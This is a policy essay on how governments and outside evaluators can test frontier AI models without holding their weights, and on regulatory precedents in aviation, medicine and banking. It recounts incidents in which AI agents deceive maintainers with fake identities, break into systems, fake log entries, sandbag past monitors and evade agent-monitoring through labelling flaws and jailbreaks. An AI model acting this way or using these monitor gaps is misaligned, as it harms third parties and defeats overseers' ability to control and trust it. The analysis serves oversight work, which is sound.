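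Protecting a company's secrets can also give it too much control. According to Goyal and colleagues, outside researchers investigating the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the researchers' report. It is reasonable to let a company remove trade secrets, but a right to remove all non-public information would let it delete the findings.

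American law partly protects a company's information once an agency has it. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The government has used this exemption to withhold the lists of trusted partners under Executive Order 14409. The Act covers only records that an agency holds, so an agency that tests through the vendor's interface has much less material whose release could be disputed than one that holds a copy of the weights.

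Companies still have reasons to worry. Prosecuting a leaker doesn't restore a secret's confidentiality. The Act is aimed at federal staff, so a private evaluator is bound mainly by its contract. Rules against disclosure also don't settle what an agency may do internally with what it has learned. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the order's confidentiality and intellectual property terms before opting in, because the details were unsettled when it was signed. It also warns that vulnerability data companies share with the government could be subpoenaed. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect companies from some liability, but only for sharing that qualifies. Foreign developers' own governments may also object to their giving a model to an American intelligence agency.

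Most of these gaps concern documents and findings, so they would exist even if the government had only an API account. Better contract terms would close many of them.

### The accident in July 2026

A model with its filters off that is given tools and told to attack a target may attack the wrong one, as happened at AISI between 25 and 28 July 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which agents practise attacks. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and deliberately allowed internet access, to match what a human attacker would have. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting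 incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the change. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which compares the two organisations' descriptions of events, adds that when a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again. It stopped only when it ran out of tokens. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

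The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says that in several cases only people's alertness stopped the attack.

AISI accepts part of the blame. Some task instructions were misconfigured, which made the challenge look impossible to the agent without going out of bounds. Nobody had told it to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone. AISI wasn't monitoring the runs in real time and noticed only when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It stopped everything within an hour of that alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

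A vendor could reasonably cite this as a reason not to trust government testers with dangerous versions of its models, although vendors have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems because someone had misconfigured an outside evaluation partner's environment. A wider search of Anthropic's records found a fourth. All four occurred in tests that the same partner had built, and Anthropic found no others as serious.

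The accident also had little to do with the depth of access. The agent needed prompts, tools, an internet connection and a model without filters, all of which a capability test through an API can include. Giving AISI activations too would not have increased the risk to the maintainer. The one difference with a copy of the weights is that the vendor could not have cut off the model. Being able to do so is a useful safeguard, but here AISI's own staff noticed the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's false reasoning would have made its actions look justified.

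Clearer instructions help but don't reliably prevent an attack. AISI's researchers replayed the attack in a simulation and edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person. Even with 16 such edits, the model continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. In one comparison, five of the other six models also frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

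Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum the two organisations disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that its alignment training has improved, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Either way, evaluators can't rely on a model's good behaviour to contain it. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance the Australian government published in November 2026, makes a similar point about prompts and built-in safeguards. It recommends short-lived credentials that testers can quickly revoke, and emergency shutdown procedures that they have tested.

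AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the accident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its evaluations around 1 October, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The pause may have been one reason. AISI's researchers had used Mythos 5.1 in their simulations by late October, so the institute got access after the release.

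### Cost, delay and leverage

Deeper access takes staff time that a developer would rather use elsewhere. Someone has to build and secure the interface, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may not have enough staff with the right experience. They suggest common standards, which would avoid negotiating each test from scratch, and having one employee coordinate the testing.

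This objection is strongest for small developers. Large developers have usually built many of the tools an evaluator would need, because their own researchers already read activations, steer models and train helpful-only versions. Anthropic's published results on models' hidden awareness of being tested depended on such tools. The extra work is mainly in making the tools safe for outsiders to use, and the company can reuse that work for its next model.

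How much a developer loses from delay depends more on how long a test takes than on how much access evaluators have. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues tell developers to allow for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans, and tell customers to expect possible delays. A developer loses that time whether the government has an API account or the weights. Deeper access can save time, for example when one pass with log-probabilities replaces thousands of samples. A developer can avoid part of the delay by giving evaluators an earlier checkpoint and leaving only a short final comparison for the release version, provided that further training hasn't changed the model much.

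Vendors' concern about the government's power over them is better founded. Levi and colleagues expect that companies outside the voluntary programme may be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become expected standards. A company that agrees to limited access might therefore find it hard to refuse more later.

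The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes this fear easier to understand. An agency unhappy with a supplier's contract terms could use an ambiguous test result against it, and if the result were classified, the supplier might be unable to contest it. The NSA's position is especially awkward because it both evaluates models and has uses for them. A vendor that lets the NSA test an unreleased model with strong hacking skills has to trust the agency not to use the model before its release.

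Giving the government its own copy of the weights would make that worse, because it could keep using the model after the contract ended or for purposes the vendor had forbidden. The vendor's main remedies would be to sue or to refuse to supply the next version. A vendor that keeps the weights can end the government's access when the agreed test is over. Limits on how the government may use the findings would still matter, as would separating the staff who test a model from those who buy it.

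## Giving deep access without handing over the weights

A vendor can let an agency experiment on its model's weights without handing them over. It can run the experiments on its own machines, let evaluators work in its offices, or load the model and the agency's questions into hardware that hides the model from the agency and the questions from the vendor.

| | Research API | Secure enclave | Embedded assessment |
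|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency puts in | Prompts, probes, steering vectors, training examples | Encrypted questions and a way to grade the answers | Its staff |
| What comes out | Activations, scores and answers, up to a limit | Only what both sides agreed to release | Findings, after the company has reviewed them |
| What the vendor sees | Every experiment | Ideally, only the agreed result | Most of what the evaluators do |
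| Whom the agency must trust | The vendor, to run the right model and return real numbers | The chip maker, and whoever checked the software | The vendor, to show complete records |
| Whom the vendor must trust | The evaluators, to protect their account | The chip maker, and whoever checked the software | The evaluators, to keep its secrets |
| Best suited to | Probes, steering, fine-tuning attacks | Finished tests with secret questions | Monitoring, agents' permissions, training, accidents |

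### A research API

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a model is aware of being tested. A research API would let it upload two sets of prompts, one of obvious tests and one of real requests, and choose a layer. The vendor's machines run the prompts, record that layer's activations and fit a probe to the agency's labels. The agency then sends its actual test and gets back the model's answers with the probe's score for each token. If the scores are high, it can request a second run in which the machines subtract the probe's direction from the activations, and see whether the answers change. For a fine-tuning attack, the agency uploads examples, a loss function and a number of steps, then queries the altered model, whose weights stay with the vendor.

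Apollo Research's proposal for access to activations and a steering interface would be a small version of this. Tlaie and Farrell list other operations such an interface could offer, including concept erasure, which removes a feature from the activations to test whether a behaviour depended on it.

A fixed menu of operations is fairly easy to secure, but a tester who needs a new operation has to wait for the vendor to add it. An interface that runs the tester's own code avoids the wait, but the code could copy the weights into its output, so the vendor has to limit that output.

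Even honest-looking numbers can give weights away. A weight matrix W turns a list of numbers x into another list, y = W · x. If x has d numbers, someone who collects d independent pairs can set them side by side as matrices X and Y and solve

W = Y · X⁻¹

If a model has a width of 12,288, the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix over a single transcript of about that many tokens could be enough to work out the matrix. The interface should therefore never return both. Whole layers are harder to copy because they aren't linear, but activations from neighbouring layers would still help a rival train an imitation.

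A cap on the number of bytes also helps. The lie detector that Goyal and colleagues built used 256 numbers from each hidden layer, which is 512 bytes per layer at two bytes each. If malicious code used that allowance to smuggle out a model the size of Kimi K3, it would need

1.4 × 10¹² / 512 ≈ 2.7 billion replies

so a vendor could permit a great many useful experiments before theft became practical.

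An evaluator's account is a weak point. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that remote testing often exposes credentials over the internet, and that leaked keys can keep working for months. An intruder who gained deep access to the model might steal its weights, remove safety controls or plant a backdoor.

A research API could also serve versions of a model saved during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 generated remarks about being tested in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20% later. Such behaviour can become more common and then stop being visible, so a tester who sees only the finished model may miss it. Serving these versions costs the developer relatively little, and the tests can run alongside training without delaying a release. A cautious developer could start by running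 the evaluator's tests itself.

The vendor still sees every prompt, label and hypothesis, so a research API is a poor place for classified work.

### A secure enclave

An enclave can keep the questions from the vendor and the weights from the agency:

1. The two sides agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions and grades the answers, and on what it may release.
2. The hardware attests that it has loaded this program and nothing else.
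3. The vendor encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them, and the agency does the same with its questions.
4. The program runs the test, releases the agreed result and deletes the rest.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has piloted this approach with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic.

Tlaie and Farrell distinguish input privacy from output privacy. An enclave provides input privacy, but output privacy depends on what the program releases. A total score out of 200 carries at most log₂(201), or about 7.7 bits, so the vendor learns almost nothing about the questions and the agency learns almost nothing about the weights. But the agency can't find out why the model failed either. If the scaffold cut off a long file, the agency would see only a low score and might think the model was safe. A better rule would be to release full transcripts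 to the agency alone. The vendor would then face the same risk of imitation as with an ordinary API, but no greater risk to the weights.

Frontier models are hard to fit into this arrangement. Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes, so it needs at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the protection has to cover the links between them. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown from this protection only for a small model on one chip. The slowdown was worst when the chip handled one request at a time, as it would when an evaluator runs a single long hacking task. The agency would probably also have to pay for whole machines, because the vendor couldn't serve other customers from them during the test.

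Tests with tools are also difficult because either a simulated network has to run inside the enclave, or the model's commands have to travel through an encrypted connection to the agency's computers. Probes and fine-tuning are possible in principle, but each new experiment changes the program, so both sides have to inspect it again. For now, enclaves look most useful for running a finished test whose questions must stay secret.

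### Evaluators inside the company

In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but not yet feasible. Companies began hosting it in 2026. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within the company that develops the model, with access similar to an employee's. They can test internal systems, question staff and read internal records.

In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR (2026) reports that he found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR published.

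Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that changing one setting removed the label. They also report that a bug left the agents' sub-agents unmonitored, and that basic jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors, even when Rein warned them about the attack. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

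The labelling flaw was in the software around the model, so a government with its own copy of the weights could not have found it. METR used the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which concluded that AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

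The other early case is the investigation at OpenAI after its agents, coordinating through an unsanctioned message board, broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The investigators were two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but invited them back twice when their data proved inadequate, for a total of six days. According to Redwood Research, they mostly studied the period from 7 to 13 July. The investigation's scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned repairs.

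METR and Redwood couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. This was a serious limitation because they had to infer the reasons for the model's decisions from records. After its own accident with Mythos 5, AISI could replay the attack and change one detail at a time to see what affected the model's decision.

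The records were also flawed. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing. The agents had also learned to fake entries, and in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, the commands didn't match what the agents had done. The investigators had no direct access to the infrastructure data that might have filled the gaps. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The analysis cost about $400,000, or 4% of CAISI's annual budget.

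### What companies promised and what they have done

In September, Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He described a team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access", and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

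On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training.
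- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using samples of its checkpoints and monitoring records.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. It will have at least one internal-only model and raw chains of thought.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the announcement, and in those passages only Goodfire's assignment explicitly involves model internals. An agency that wants activations would have to ask for them.

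The programme is also narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee outside an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

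Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but doesn't think they fulfil the pledge. That seems fair. The pilots give much more access than most outsiders have had, but an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would struggle to do the job.

### The terms of an assessment

Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would close many of these gaps. A company would give evaluators the same access as its own staff who do similar work, and anything else the evaluators request unless it has a specific reason to refuse.

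| Term | Recommendation | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agent monitoring, agents' security controls and permissions, model alignment | Part of agent monitoring and security | Agents' behaviour, mostly during one week | Tests of alignment after training |
| Duration | Continuous | Three weeks | Six days | Six weeks |
| Disclosure | Detailed public report at least every quarter | Public account of the findings | Detailed public report | Public report, without results on internal-only models |
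| Redaction | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Some context removed without notice of each omission | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The case for continuous assessment is that internal systems change quickly. Anthropic could fix a labelling flaw in March, for example, and introduce another in April with a new tool. A permanent team could retest the system after each fix and start investigating an accident without first negotiating a contract. But it would tie up scarce staff, so Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews as a temporary measure, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major changes.

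Charnock and colleagues would let a company remove sensitive details but never a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether a removal affects their conclusions. METR made such a statement in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reporting that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cases noted in the report. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a company block publication after seeing the findings. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would leave readers wondering why any missing report was not published.

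*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also ask for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use. It is harder to justify for evidence that a model deceives its developers, which a customer might want to know about immediately.

Escalation procedures set out what happens when a company ignores a finding. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be responsible for the company's response. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and the most serious ones to a government. METR's account of its work at Anthropic describes no such process. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's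 unredacted findings. But the committee is part of the organisation being assessed, and neither step brings in a regulator.

### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that results from this new access are useful. The OpenAI investigation shows why that is a problem. Suppose that evaluators search 1,300 randomly chosen records for some behaviour and find none. The rule for repeated failures puts its rate below about 3/1,300, or 0.2%, in the recorded activity. If a tenth of all activity is missing, the bound for the whole becomes

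0.9 × 0.2% + 10% ≈ 10%

because every missing action might have been bad. More days in the office wouldn't improve this figure much unless the evaluators recovered the missing records.

A company's own tests can also mislead. Charnock and colleagues describe a Claude model that was trained to seek rewards and was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, so an evaluator who only read those results would have reached the wrong conclusion despite having excellent access.

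Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around a safety claim that evaluators try to verify or falsify. Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. This is a good way to turn access into evidence because evaluators and developers can agree in advance on what would count against each claim. The fourth already looks doubtful as a general claim, since OpenAI has found that its Astra model, when prompted, can underperform on tests in ways that evade even monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

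### Can an evaluator in the building stay independent?

An evaluator who spends months with a company's staff may come to see problems as the staff do, or hope to work there. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, having their colleagues outside the company review their findings, and making them wait before joining a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. These measures reduce continuity, and few people have the skills to replace evaluators who rotate out.

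AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control. It also calls for them not to be owned by AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. METR, Redwood and Transluce took no payment from OpenAI for their assessments. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

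Even when an evaluator refuses payment, the company still controls who gets access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. In a discussion of *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, one commenter says evaluators' fear of losing access is a much better criticism than their personal ties to companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for being close to the effective altruism movement.

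The pilots do include one useful protection. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and Apollo may also explain its limits publicly. A company can still refuse requests, but it can't easily hide this from readers, who can discount the conclusions accordingly.

### If the evaluator were a government

Using cleared government staff would ease some of a vendor's worries, since the government has vetted them and federal employees can face prosecution for leaking trade secrets. The vendor might still want to approve individuals, as OpenAI does with Transluce. A government could accept objections made for specific security reasons, but it could hardly let a company choose its own inspectors.

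Classified questions would be harder to handle. Embedded evaluators typically work on the vendor's devices, where the vendor can log their activity, so typing a classified question would disclose it. The agency would need a secure room on the vendor's premises, with the agency's own machines and a copy of the model. In American facilities accredited for the most sensitive intelligence, visitors surrender their devices and uncleared people stay under escort, so the vendor's engineers might need an escort in the room.

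An enclave could avoid this, but security officials would first have to approve sending classified data, even encrypted, to hardware the government doesn't control. Until they do, dividing the work makes more sense. An embedded team could use unclassified questions to examine monitoring, training and agents' permissions, while classified questions go to a copy hosted on a government network. The embedded team could also confirm that the hosted copy is the model the company says it is.

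If the government ran the assessment, its staff would see the unredacted findings from the start, so unresolved concerns would not have to be escalated to them as a last resort. But the government might classify the findings, and then outsiders could not judge the work as they can judge METR's. An agency could still publish the scope of the assessment, the access it requested and what the vendor refused, without revealing a classified question.

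Government staff could also fear losing access. The EU's AI Office can fine a company that denies it access, but CAISI needs the developer's consent, and a developer could decline to work with it again.

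## How regulators examine proprietary aircraft, medical and bank software

Unlike CAISI, most American safety regulators don't need a company's consent to examine its products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the bank regulators have overseen proprietary commercial software for decades. They mostly study a company's records of how it designed and tested its software, and look closely at a sample. They seldom read all of the software, but they keep the right to ask for more.

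### Aircraft software

eCFR's *§ 21.33 Inspection and tests* requires a manufacturer seeking approval for a new aircraft to allow the FAA to make any inspection and any flight or ground test it needs to determine whether the aircraft complies with the rules. Once the manufacturer has shown that an aircraft matches its design, it can't change the aircraft before the FAA's test unless the agency agrees. A similar rule for AI would stop a vendor from swapping checkpoints just before a government test.

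Aircraft manufacturers usually show that their software complies with regulations by following DO-178C, a standard from the industry body RTCA. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the standard but doesn't require it. Each piece of software gets a level, from A, where a failure could cause a crash, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D. The developer sends the FAA a plan, an index that identifies the exact version, and a closing summary, and must make everything else available on request.

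FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003) described four reviews over the life of a project:

1. The planning review covers the developer's plans and coding standards.
2. The development review takes place when at least half of the requirements, design and code are typically ready. Reviewers can read the source code.
3. The verification review takes place at a similar point in testing. Reviewers also see the test cases, the results, and the object code that the source code turns into.
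4. The final review covers the finished version and any problems that remain open.

The FAA has since deleted part of this description to give its staff more flexibility, according to its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017). *Introduction to DO-178C*, a web page by Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, still describes four reviews as the typical process.

Reviewers work mainly by sampling, according to the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018). A reviewer might pick one requirement, such as a warning when two speed sensors disagree, and follow it through the design, the source code and the object code to the test that checks it. If a link is missing, the reviewer has reason to doubt the rest of the project.

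Sampling is good at finding a careless developer and bad at finding a single fatal mistake. Suppose a system has 2,000 requirements and the reviewer follows 50 of them at random. If 5% have a broken link, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If only one of the 2,000 functions is broken, the chance that a random sample includes it is 2.5%. A reviewer can improve on this by choosing the most dangerous functions instead, but has to know which ones they are.

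The FAA also checks that the software on the aircraft is the version it approved. An inspector can watch someone load the software and confirm that a checksum, a short number calculated from the file, matches the expected one. (The kind of checksum the FAA gives as an example catches accidental corruption but, unlike a cryptographic hash, not deliberate tampering.)

The FAA's review process protects trade secrets partly by letting reviewers examine code at the developer's site, where they can also question engineers and use the developer's tools. The Trade Secrets Act covers what FAA employees learn there, and it would cover CAISI's staff in the same way.

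### What delegation missed on the 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to do every review itself, so it lets "designees" do many of them. At a large manufacturer, designees are often the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries.

An optional worksheet in the 2018 guidelines helps the FAA decide how involved to be in a project. It has 25 criteria worth up to 212 points, and a higher score means less involvement. The designees' experience, independence and workload account for up to 55 points, while the novelty of the design accounts for 10. An experienced company with good designees could therefore introduce something entirely new and still score over 200. Any score above 130 gives "medium" involvement for Level A software and "low" for Level C. The manufacturer normally prepares the safety assessment that determines the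 software's level.

Regulatory review of proprietary software failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

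Boeing's employees already had some of the relevant facts. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, an employee authorised to represent the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data. Nobody passed these concerns on to the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that a pilot responds within four seconds. Boeing wasn't required to share the test result and didn't do so.

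Boeing also didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought more FAA scrutiny. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that included FAA representatives, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) for the FAA. The panel found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function", as Reuters reported. It also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, that they knew too little about MCAS, and that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees who held FAA authority (summarised in Insurance Journal, 2019).

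The Department of Transportation's inspector general likewise found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA didn't completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the process did not ensure that Boeing staff doing delegated certification work were adequately independent.

The FAA had the legal power to see everything. Its staff could have learned from the code that MCAS relied on one sensor, but only if they had first thought MCAS was worth examining. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. Giving manufacturers this duty seems right because they know their own systems, but they still have to recognise what is dangerous.

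AI agencies could easily end up in the FAA's position, since they also have few specialists and depend on the developer to point out what is new. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would oversee the private auditors of AI companies and could revoke their accreditation. This body could discipline an auditor who gives in to a client, but it wouldn't help an honest auditor if the developer never disclosed the equivalent of MCAS.

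### Medical devices

A company that wants to sell a new infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream, usually has to submit information about the pump's software to the FDA first. The agency's June 2023 guidance sets two levels of documentation. The "enhanced" level applies if, without any measures to reduce the risk, a software failure could probably kill or seriously injure someone.

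At both of the FDA's documentation levels, the company describes what the software does and how its parts fit together, and supplies its risk analysis, requirements, test results, version history and a list of known bugs. At the enhanced level, it adds the detailed design and the results of tests on individual components. Neither list includes the source code. The FDA's reviewers mostly see the company's account of its software and the evidence for that account, much as CAISI would if a developer sent it a system card with the test logs attached.

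The FDA can ask for more information during a review and can also inspect factories. Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets inspectors enter at reasonable times, and for some devices they can examine a wide range of records, though not most financial or sales data. Since February 2026 they can also see companies' internal audit reports, which companies could withhold under the previous rules. The Act also makes it an offence for officials to reveal trade secrets they learn through inspections.

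The agency has examined source code mainly when it had reason to doubt that the usual evidence was enough. Between 2005 and 2009 it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Software was a common cause. In one failure, called key bounce, the pump counted a single key press more than once, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could set the pump to 100.

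In April 2010 the FDA gave pump manufacturers the option of submitting their code for its experts to analyse before the formal review. FDA researchers already used static analysis to investigate devices that had failed. In static analysis, a program follows the possible paths through the code without running it and flags places where, for instance, the software could use a value before setting it. Testers might never hit that path, because it may depend on an unusual sequence of alarms and key presses.

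Static analysis also raises false alarms, and it can't show whether the programmers intended the right dose. But the offer is a useful precedent. The FDA started with a class of devices that had a bad record, rather than demanding every company's code for every product, and it used a method that could find faults the ordinary submissions had missed.

### Banks and the models they buy

A bank may use one company's model to estimate which borrowers will default and another's to detect money laundering. The vendors often keep the details secret, even from the bank. The bank is still responsible for checking that the models work, and the regulator examines whether it has done so.

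Federal law (12 U.S.C. § 481) lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The Bank Service Company Act also lets them examine many outside companies that provide services to banks, though it is less clear how far it covers a vendor that only licenses a model. Examination reports are confidential, and giving examiners privileged documents doesn't waive the privilege against anyone else. These protections make it easier for a bank to be candid with an examiner than with a regulator whose files might later reach a competitor.

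At the largest banks, some examiners have traditionally worked on site all year. Charnock and colleagues cite this kind of oversight in banking, nuclear power and meat production as a precedent for embedded assessments of AI developers. The strictest is the nuclear rule, 10 C.F.R. § 50.70, which requires a plant's operator to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors office space and the same access as regular employees. The plant's staff may not warn others that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. By comparison, allowing an AI evaluator to speak only to employees on an approved list looks very restrictive.

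In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, usually known as SR 11-7, on how banks should manage the risks of models. The agencies acknowledged that a bank might not get full access to a vendor's code, and told banks in that position to rely more on other evidence. The bank should obtain the vendor's explanation of the design, its test results and the model's known limitations, then test the model itself and monitor its results.

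One method is sensitivity analysis. The bank changes one input x by a small amount h and sees how much the model's output f changes:

sensitivity ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h

If an applicant's debts rise and nothing else changes, the estimated chance of default should normally rise too. If it falls, the bank should ask the vendor why. The bank can also compare the model with a simpler one it built itself and look into cases where their estimates differ.

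Outcomes provide another check. Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default. The bank should expect about 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

if the defaults are independent. If 260 borrowers default, that is more than four standard deviations too many. Defaults tend to come together in a recession, so the result isn't proof of a bad model, but the bank clearly has to investigate.

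These are all black-box tests. They work fairly well for banks because a bank's model has a narrow job and its predictions can eventually be compared with actual outcomes. A government assessing whether a model could help people build weapons can't wait for those outcomes. SR 11-7 also told banks to plan for losing a vendor, and a similar plan would have helped the Pentagon when it had to replace Claude.

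On 17 April 2026, bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their earlier guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as more risk-based and likely to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. The guidance still covers validation of vendors' products but excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

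Banks therefore have no model-risk guidance for the closed models that are hardest to validate. An opinion piece in American Banker complains that bankers have to sort out many of these questions themselves. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, so they may fill the gap later. Examiners' legal powers haven't changed, so a bank that uses a commercial language model to make loan decisions can still expect questions about it. The methods in the old guidance would be a sensible place to start.

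### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Before 2015, car makers ran most of the official emissions tests on their own cars in a laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's regulator checked some of the results. In each test the car stood on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds, so anyone could write software to recognise the schedule.

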